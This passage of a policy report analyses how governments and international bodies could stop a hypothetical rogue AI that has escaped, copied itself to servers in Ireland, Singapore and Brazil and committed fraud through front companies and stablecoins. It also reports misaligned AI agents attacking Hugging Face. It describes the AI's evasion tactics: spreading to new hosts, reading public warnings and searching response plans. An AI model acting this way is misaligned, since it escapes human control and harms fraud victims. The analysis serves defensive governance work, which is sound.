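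If Brazil's officials are still reviewing the evidence after a week, Brazil has not necessarily breached its duty of due diligence, because a judge may reasonably want proof before cutting off a paying customer. Brazil can move quickly once it has a court order. In August 2024 a Supreme Court justice ordered the country's internet providers to block the social network X, and many had done so by the next day. American officials would still have several options during the review.

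| Measure | Who has to agree | Likely speed | Effect on the Brazilian copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the server's data through the Budapest Convention | Brazilian authorities | Hours to days | Keeps evidence; the copy continues to run |
| Ask the host to suspend its customer | The host | Minutes, if it believes the request | Stops the copy |
| Freeze the AI's money | The bank, the stablecoin issuer or a court | Hours to weeks | Stops it once the prepaid rent runs out |
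| Block the server's traffic on American networks | American network companies | Hours | Protects some American victims until the AI uses another route |
| Delete the copy remotely | Nobody in practice, but Brazil in law | Hours, if the FBI can get in | Stops the copy; probably violates Brazil's sovereignty |

The delay in Brazil also creates a problem for Singapore. If Singapore's police switch off their server immediately, the Brazilian copy may notice and start looking for new hosts, but waiting for Brazil gives the AI more time to copy itself. A sensible compromise would be for the police to copy the server's data and watch its traffic for a day or two while officials press the Brazilian host to suspend its customer. If the AI began to spread during that time, Singapore should act without waiting for Brazil.

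A longer delay would gradually strengthen the legal case against Brazil. If its government ignored solid evidence for several weeks while the frauds continued, the United States could plausibly argue that Brazil had breached its duty of due diligence. Countermeasures might then be lawful, if the United States accepted that the duty was binding and gave Brazil notice. Even so, with $60 million in fraud at stake, deleting the copy without permission would probably be a mistake. The AI might already have moved to another Brazilian host, and the FBI would need the Brazilian government's help after offending it.

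## What can international bodies do today?

The United Nations Security Council is the only international body that could legally oblige Brazil to disconnect the AI in the worked case, and so far it has only discussed AI. The others can share information, bring governments together or make recommendations that a government is free to ignore.

| Body or channel | The most it can do | Who would then have to act |
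|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Inform: publish assessments | Any government that reads them |
| US–China incident channel | Inform: pass on a warning | Washington or Beijing |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Inform: test models and compare results | Developers and regulators |
| Interpol | Inform: carry requests between police forces | National police |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance; summits | Convene governments, companies and experts | Governments |
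| UN General Assembly | Recommend, by majority vote | Governments |
| Financial Action Task Force; Financial Stability Board | Recommend financial rules, with pressure on countries that ignore them | Finance ministries, regulators and banks |
| UN Security Council | Bind: order states to cut off trade and communications | Every UN member |

### The Security Council's powers

The UN Security Council has 15 members. A binding decision takes nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, including the interruption of economic relations and of postal, radio and "other means of communication". If those would not be enough,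 it can authorise force under Article 42.

These words date from 1945, but they are broad enough to cover rented servers and crypto payments. If the AI were disabling hospitals in several countries, the Council could require every state to disconnect listed servers, freeze the accounts that paid for them and forbid companies to rent the AI new ones. Brazil would then be legally required to act, as would the country of any fourth host.

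The duty would fall on governments, so each would need a domestic law that let it give orders to companies. The American president already has one in the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, which lets him carry out Article 41 measures by restricting economic relations and communications between the United States and foreign countries. He could use it without a war or threat of war, which section 706 requires before he can close wire facilities.

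It is uncertain whether a rogue AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* calls the implications of AI for Article 39 underdeveloped, and argues that the Security Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them. But in 2014, with no enemy involved, the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although it ordered no sanctions. An AI that was shutting down hospitals would probably qualify too, but one that had committed $60 million in fraud almost certainly would not.

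The UN Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to freeze terrorists' money. But in 2020, a dispute between the United States and China delayed its first resolution on Covid-19 until 1 July, nearly four months after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. Even a response within 17 days could be too slow if an AI can start a new copy every day.

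A veto is most likely when a permanent member wants to protect one of its own companies or military programmes. China could block measures against a Chinese developer's model, and the United States could do the same for an American one. A member might also veto measures because it disputes who was behind the AI. After a veto, the General Assembly meets to debate it, but can only recommend action.

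Someone would also have to draw up the list of servers. The NYU Center finds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and its permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. It recommends adapting existing arrangements, for example through regular briefings and the expert groups that already monitor sanctions. That is realistic advice for sanctions that last for years, but those groups do not work fast enough to respond within hours.

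A sanctions list would sometimes name the wrong people. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on one of the UN Security Council's terrorism lists, because the EU had not told him the evidence or let him answer it. An Irish contractor listed for work he had done for the AI in good faith could make a similar complaint.

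### The session of September 2026

The UN Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). France convened another on 23 September 2026, the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). At that meeting, the Council heard from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

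Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all asked for better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared way of reporting one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for fast and accurate reporting, and for secure channels on which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about emerging threats. Amodei wanted international reporting of serious incidents, common testing standards and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Better reporting would help governments detect and identify a rogue AI, but it would not settle who has the authority to order its servers shut down.

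Bengio criticized the companies much more sharply than they criticized themselves. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that their race "is not a law of nature" and that they could choose to slow down. He acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as marketing, but said that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said the model his staff used to defend against the July attack was Chinese, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A government that banned Chinese models for security reasons might therefore have slowed the response to an American company's agents.

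The governments disagreed about what the UN should do next. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, promised to make control of AI central to the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. The United States opposed a "new global governance structure". Its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with one (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The session ended without an agreement (RMF24, *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*).

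Kratsios was objecting to permanent regulation, so the United States could still vote for measures against one dangerous AI. A president who saw American hospitals failing might badly want the Council's help. But the preparation that would make such a vote useful, such as agreed evidence and a list of people to call, requires some of the structure that Kratsios's government rejects. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been shut out.

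### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They write annual reports and shorter briefs on non-military AI, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it (*Preliminary Report*, 2026). Bengio therefore goes beyond what his panel may do when he asks governments for new rules.

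Its first brief, published two days before the Council met, concerns the attack on Hugging Face. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief separates two kinds of failure. In the first, a system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, which happens less often as systems become more competent. In the second, misalignment, a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. Greater competence can make misalignment worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively. The panel placed the OpenAI agents in the second category. It also found that several layers of protection had failed together: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

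The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, according to the panel's page for it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity only as options. Some press coverage, including dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, went further than the brief. The panel also noted that stopping these agents is no evidence that people could stop more capable ones, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

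That last suggestion could be useful if the Security Council ever had to decide whether a rogue AI threatened the peace. Ambassadors who distrust each other's intelligence agencies might accept a finding by 40 independent scientists. But the panel has no power to obtain evidence. Its brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR and Redwood Research's investigation, whose scope OpenAI had agreed to, so the brief has the same gaps as those accounts. It was published two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a scientific assessment, but the authorities in the worked case would need an answer the same day.

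According to the brief, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This applies to every body in the table, and the hosts in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil have the same problem on a small scale.

### Bridgetown and the Paris Call

On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. Guterres also wants countries to report serious incidents across borders.

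The UN and Barbados did not intend their Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety to produce a treaty. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the hosts' closing declaration a political appeal without firm funding, and finds no evidence that the US or China had committed to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor must decide how hard to push for the declaration.

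At the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to such incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. An AI looking for a fourth host might be harder to stop if it chose a country with no team to respond to the FBI. A few dozen more teams would cost little compared with the $3 billion that Guterres hopes to raise for a fund to build countries' AI capacity, and they would also help against ordinary hackers.

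Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that small states should have the right to cut off a model as a condition of buying it, and that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. The first proposal would protect a government from a model it had bought, but it would not affect an escaped copy, because that copy was never sold to the government. The second is closer to what the victims in the worked case need, though they would still face the difficulties of suing the developer.

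France has tried to recruit companies as well as governments. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a country. This requirement would give a voluntary text some force, because few developers would want to lose the European market. However, it would have to work before an AI escapes, since one that already trades through a front company wouldn't apply for market access.

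Diplomats will have another chance to take this up on 15 December, when the General Assembly is due to meet on AI. Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures* reports that the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all governments, will take place in New York in May 2027. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue, in July 2026, had never before joined a discussion of AI. In September, 22 governments led by Finland and Norway agreed to explore creating a new international institution.

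### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, but that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two governments have described the arrangement separately. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement of 26 September. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

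Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail on 10 November, saying that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgement in control. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November.

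Shortly before that meeting, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments had not published an alert threshold either. Before the September summit, Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* described a system for incidents that rise to "a national security level". That wording leaves each government to decide which incidents qualify.

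Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Taken literally, that threshold would have required Washington to send Beijing alerts for much of the summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

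The worked case might not trigger an alert under Chan's threshold, because $60 million is a small sum for two economies of that size. Under Triolo's, an alert would depend on whether the AI had broken into anything in America or China or had only lied to people. The channel also depends on what the governments know, and Triolo observes that both would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and the developer in the worked case could argue that it need not tell even California, so the American official on the channel might not know about the incident.

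Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes each side reluctant to reveal much. But he accepts that talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks exchanging views about risk is the most realistic goal for now. Triolo believes a channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they share.

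A hotline for AI incidents could go unanswered, particularly if Beijing suspected that the incident was an attack. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

The channel is still worth having, mainly because officials might otherwise mistake a rogue AI for an attack by China, as some players did in RAND's exercise. A prompt message saying "this model is ours, we have lost control of it, and here is how to recognise it" might prevent that mistake and let the two countries work together. The receiving government would have to believe the message, which is more likely if the two sides have already exchanged a few reports about minor incidents. That is a good reason to set the threshold for alerts low at first, even though most alerts would require no action.

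A warning would not stop the AI in the worked case, because neither Washington nor Beijing can order Brazil to do anything.

### Scientists, bankers and police

The AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China or Brazil. The institutes could agree in advance on how to recognise a copy of a known model on a seized server, even after someone had trained it further, so that police in Singapore and Ireland would reach the same answer. They could also run joint exercises. But they generally test models with the developers' agreement, and none of them can order a developer or a host to switch a model off.

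The **Financial Action Task Force** influences how banks treat their customers, though it has no power over servers either. Governments created it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. If a country falls seriously short, the task force puts it on a public list, and foreign banks become more cautious about dealing with it. The task force already asks countries to find the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. Its standards also cover crypto exchanges, which should pass on details of the sender and recipient with a transfer.

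The Wyoming company would pass a careless check because it has a human nominee. The task force could tell banks what an account looks like when software is giving the instructions, for example payments at all hours to contractors who have never met anyone from the company. It could also press governments to ensure that stablecoin issuers act quickly on foreign requests. Such guidance takes months to write and often years to reach national law, so it would have to exist before the AI escaped. It also wouldn't cover payments between private wallets, which involve no bank or exchange.

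The Financial Stability Board coordinates the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the large economies. In 2025 it published a common format for financial firms to report operational failures, including cyber incidents. If the format had a field for suspected autonomous AI, regulators could compare suspicious payrolls and customers across countries. The Board cannot require anyone to use the format, and a fraud of $60 million is far too small to threaten the financial system it monitors.

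Interpol, which links the police of 196 countries, would probably be the most useful of these bodies in the worked case. It runs a secure network day and night and has a procedure for asking another country to stop a suspicious payment, but it has no officers who can arrest people or seize machines. In July 2024 a firm in Singapore sent $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste held by fraudsters posing as a supplier. Singapore's police used the procedure, and within days the authorities in Timor-Leste had withheld $39 million of it. The AI controls almost exactly that amount, although its stablecoins could move much faster.

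Interpol's notices mostly concern people, so one could help find the nominee if he fled. Interpol could use another type of notice, which describes criminal methods, to warn police elsewhere about how the AI recruits contractors and rents servers. Its constitution forbids it from taking part in political or military matters, which could keep it out of a case where governments suspected each other.

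Its network could also help police in different countries act at the same time. Ireland, Singapore and Brazil are all members, so the FBI could send their police the same evidence in one message and propose a time for all three to act. Each force would still need authority under its own country's law to disconnect the server. If Brazil's police could not get a court order by then, the other two would need to know before they switched anything off.

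## What do the rules for epidemics, nuclear accidents, chemical weapons and air crashes show?

Epidemics, nuclear accidents, chemical weapons and air crashes can all require several countries to act together, and governments already have treaties or binding rules for each. None of these rules lets an international body shut anything down. They are better at getting governments to share information, though even that often requires a government to admit something embarrassing.

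### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations bind 197 states. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, to cover any event that can spread disease across borders. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. If the event may be an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment.

WHO can act without this notice by asking the government to verify reports from doctors or journalists, and the government must reply within 24 hours. If the government then declines WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO should warn other countries. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that this warning was optional until recently.

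WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the affected government and a committee of experts. If the government has not agreed within 48 hours, the director-general can proceed without its agreement. The government may put its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement.

The declaration obliges other countries to do very little. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless extended. The Regulations define them as non-binding advice, but they serve as a benchmark for national measures, according to the American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*. A country that goes further, for example by turning travellers away, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. WHO cannot inspect anything in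 a country without its government's consent, or penalise a government that refuses.

WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 and declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. It advised against general bans on travel and trade, but Canada and Australia stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries. Völkerrechtsblog's *Creating Legal Effects for the WHO's International Health Regulations (2005)* finds that states widely ignored the recommendations, "with devastating effects", and suggests making future recommendations binding by changing one word of the Regulations.

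The Covid-19 pandemic complicates that proposal. WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases on 1 January 2020 and received an answer on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. The expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. He too advised against restricting travel or trade. The United States announced restrictions the next day, and virtually all countries eventually imposed some, according to *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023). Critics have questioned the initial advice, and WHO changed it during the pandemic. If the recommendations had been binding, countries might have had to keep their borders open on advice that WHO later abandoned. National measures can also go too far, and Taylor and Yamin (2020) describe some of those taken in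 recent emergencies as overbroad.

Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, but leave the recommendations non-binding. They also create a committee of member states that can discuss compliance but cannot punish anyone. Eleven states rejected the amendments, including the United States, Germany and Brazil. Most did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, but the United States objected to what it saw as interference with its sovereignty. It left WHO in January 2026.

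Under the same timetable, Brazil would have three days to assess and report the server in the worked case, and consultations could take two more. An AI that started one copy a day would have five new copies by the time anyone declared an emergency.

### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not publicly admit the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries respond to it.

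The duty to warn applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and could affect safety in another country. Under the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), the state responsible for the site must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the countries at risk. It must then promptly pass on what it knows about the cause, the release and the likely spread. Every member keeps a contact point available at all times. The convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

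The convention gives nobody the power to declare an emergency or inspect the site. If one member accuses another of breaking the rules, they must negotiate for up to a year before either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of both when it joins. The duty to report accidents covers reactors, fuel plants, waste and several other civilian and military sources. The list does not mention nuclear weapons, but states may report accidents with them voluntarily.

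Compliance is hard to measure, because unreported accidents may never become known. Japan informed the IAEA about the trouble at Fukushima on 11 March 2011, the day of the tsunami. But in the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no state has ever acknowledged being the source. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so the duty to notify may not have applied. The state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it matters to other countries, and it has an obvious incentive to conclude that it doesn't.

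The second convention sets out how countries help each other. It has 131 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Members tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. A state that needs help asks for it, and each other member decides whether to provide it, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. In 1987 Brazil asked the IAEA for help after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine containing caesium, which killed four people.

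Under the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), the state that asks for help directs the work on its own territory. It must also give the helpers immunity for what they do on duty, and it may not sue them over damage and must handle claims that others bring against them. The protection against claims does not cover wilful misconduct, and states can opt out of parts of these rules.

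In the worked case, similar terms agreed beforehand could save days of negotiation if Singapore invited American engineers to examine its server, but they would not help if a government did not ask for outside help.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides the strongest right of inspection. Members must declare their chemical weapons and certain factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit them. *CWC Treaty Article 09* also lets any member request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory to settle a question about compliance.

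Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection requested by another member. The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. If the Council is deadlocked, the inspection goes ahead, whereas in the UN Security Council one permanent member can prevent action.

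The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. It must record the vehicles that leave in the meantime. It can also protect its secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting the inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which they choose at random.

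No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Syria, which joined in 2013, was the obvious candidate. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the country's civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government.

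Other governments relied on a different procedure, the investigation of alleged use. The International Peace Institute (2017) reports that the OPCW can deploy a team in under 24 hours because it has permanent inspectors and money set aside. Getting to the scene can take much longer. After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, inspectors did not reach the site until 21 April, partly because it was unsafe.

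Nobody has used the stronger procedure, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The accuser might also have to reveal how it got its information, and might face an inspection in return. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but the lack of any such inspections doesn't show whether it did.

OPCW members can suspend the rights of a state that breaks the rules, recommend sanctions or refer the matter to the Security Council. In April 2021, three years after the chemical attack in Douma, they suspended Syria's right to vote, the first time they had done so to any member.

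### Air crashes

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating air crashes. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. It must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, of crashes involving all but the smallest aircraft. Each of the notified countries can send a representative, who has access to the wreckage and other evidence and may bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. Within 30 days, investigators should publish a preliminary account or send one to the other countries. They should finish the final report within a year if possible.

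The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and it may not assign blame. Cockpit recordings and witnesses' statements normally stay with the investigators, unless a national authority decides that releasing them matters more than the harm this could do to future investigations. These protections would also suit the proposed American investigator of AI incidents.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that the international aviation system collects evidence well but can do little to stop a dangerous product. The first aircraft crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Within a month, Indonesian investigators reported that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed its nose down. Airlines kept flying the model, and on 10 March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The International Civil Aviation Organization has no power to ground aircraft, so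 each country's regulator had to decide for itself. China grounded the model the next day. The United States, where Boeing builds it, waited until 13 March, after most other countries had acted.

The country that leads an investigation may also be responsible for the crash. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran led the investigation, and specialists in France did not read the flight recorders until July. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took a complaint against Iran to ICAO's council in January 2024, four years after the crash.

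### What the regimes have in common

Most of these rules are useful mainly because they prepare participants before an emergency begins. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds three functions shared by arrangements for nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure: participants commit in advance to notify each other and coordinate, they use compatible procedures, and they have a permanent place to compare information and plan a response. AI developers' safety policies mostly concern prevention, and Mengesha argues that this leaves a gap when prevention fails, because no company or government knows what the others would do.

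Compatible procedures include a shared vocabulary. The IAEA's scale for nuclear events runs from 0 to 7, so officials in different countries do not have to argue during a crisis about what "serious" means. The final rating can still come late. Japan first put the main Fukushima accident at level 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the tsunami. For AI, the *Playbook* and *AI Loss of Control Risk* differ on how serious the worked case is, so governments would first have to choose a scale.

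Mengesha argues that coordination is harder for AI because incidents do not fit neatly into categories, there may be less time to respond, and governments cannot safely learn from a series of disasters as they did in older fields. He also cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the dangerous threshold was, they stopped contributing enough, even though they all wanted to avoid the catastrophe.

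His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, and participants could forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. In the worked case, a plan might commit the Irish host to suspend a customer within an hour of a verified police request. If the Brazilian host's plan required a court order, officials would know about the mismatch before an AI could exploit it.

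Countries could start such registries at home or in small groups, which is more realistic than waiting for a global treaty. Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments. The record in health and aviation offers some support. For example, China and other countries grounded the 737 MAX without an international order. But a plan is useful only if the organisation can carry it out. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they did not intend to follow, and that governments might mistake a full registry for real preparation.

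### Where a rogue AI differs

Unlike a virus, a rogue AI might read a public warning about itself and move its money or start new copies. It would also have good reason to search a registry for the response plans. Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the plans, mainly to protect sensitive information, and this would also help keep them from the AI. Under the health rules, WHO can warn governments in confidence before it tells the public. Warnings about a rogue AI should follow the same order, with the public warning held back until the authorities have frozen the AI's money and disconnected the known servers, unless people need to know sooner to protect themselves.

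In a chemical weapons case, the inspected state can also work against the response by moving or destroying evidence. Recording the vehicles that leave a site makes this harder. But a rogue AI's software could be moved over a network, and the 120 hours or more between the first notice and access would be far too long. Investigators would need the host to copy the server's contents before its customer noticed anything.

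**Private evidence.** The treaties bind governments, which rely on others for the facts. Hospitals and laboratories in many countries must report certain diseases, and nuclear operators need a licence and answer to a regulator. But a cloud host usually has no duty to report a customer's strange behaviour, so Brazil could not notify anyone about the AI until the AI's host or the FBI had told the Brazilian government.

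Aviation deals with this problem by requiring airliners to carry flight recorders, which collect much of the evidence before a crash. Hosts could keep better records of who rents their machines and how customers pay. But recording everything that runs on a server would expose the private data of many innocent customers, whereas a cockpit recorder mostly captures two pilots at work.

A crash also has one site, and normally one country leads the investigation. In the worked case, the servers are in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, and each country could claim to lead. Countries can agree on a single leader, as Ukraine did when it handed the Netherlands the investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. That agreement took days, and it would be better for the three countries to have one ready.

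Epidemics are a closer match because viruses also copy themselves, but health officials have a reliable way to decide when an outbreak is over. For Ebola, they wait 42 days after the last possible exposure to a known patient, which is twice the longest incubation period. An AI has no incubation period, and a copy could sit on a disk for a year until a program or an accomplice started it. For an AI, 42 quiet days would therefore be much weaker evidence that the threat was over.

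**Rivals' secrets.** Managed access might be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular server holds the escaped model, because inspectors would not need to see anything else on the machine. It would work less well if they had to find out why a Chinese or American laboratory had lost control of its model. They might need to examine the weights and training methods, which the laboratory would want to hide. Governments exempted nuclear weapons accidents from mandatory reporting, and they may well want a similar exception for military AI.

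The table sets out the powers in each regime. In the second row, the convention on assistance has no separate duty to report.

| Regime | Who must report, and how fast | Who declares an emergency | What others must then do | Who may inspect | What happens if a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | The affected government, within 24 hours of its assessment | WHO's director-general | Nothing binding, but they must justify stricter travel measures | WHO's experts, with the government's consent | WHO may warn other countries |
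| Nuclear assistance | Nobody; a state may ask for help | Nobody | Say promptly whether they can help | Experts whom the state has invited | It receives no help |
| Nuclear notification | The state responsible for the site, "forthwith" | Nobody | Nothing; the IAEA passes on the warning | Nobody | Arbitration or a court case after a year, unless the state has opted out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Members declare weapons and certain factories in advance | Nobody; any member can request a challenge inspection | The challenged state must admit inspectors unless 31 of the Council's 41 members block the request | OPCW inspectors, at any location | Loss of rights, recommended sanctions or referral to the Security Council |
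| Annex 13 | The country where the aircraft crashed, with minimal delay | Nobody; national regulators can ground aircraft | The country where it crashed must investigate and admit the other countries' representatives | That country's investigators and the representatives | Other countries can complain to ICAO's council |

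## What authority would a commission need, and who would control it?

A commission here means a standing international body with a mandate to respond to rogue AI, and none exists. To be of much use in the worked case, it would need the power to make a private host in another country disconnect a customer within hours, which no international body has today.

### Existing proposals

Most published proposals aim to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI and offer much less for dealing with one that has already escaped. Many are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that states accept the agency's inspectors partly in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as the strongest precedents for binding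 rules on AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on treaties from both regimes for an early draft that would have halted dangerous AI development worldwide.

The IAEA began with limited authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. The paper also discusses a rival proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation, modelled on the agencies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force. It would mainly check whether governments regulate their own AI companies properly.

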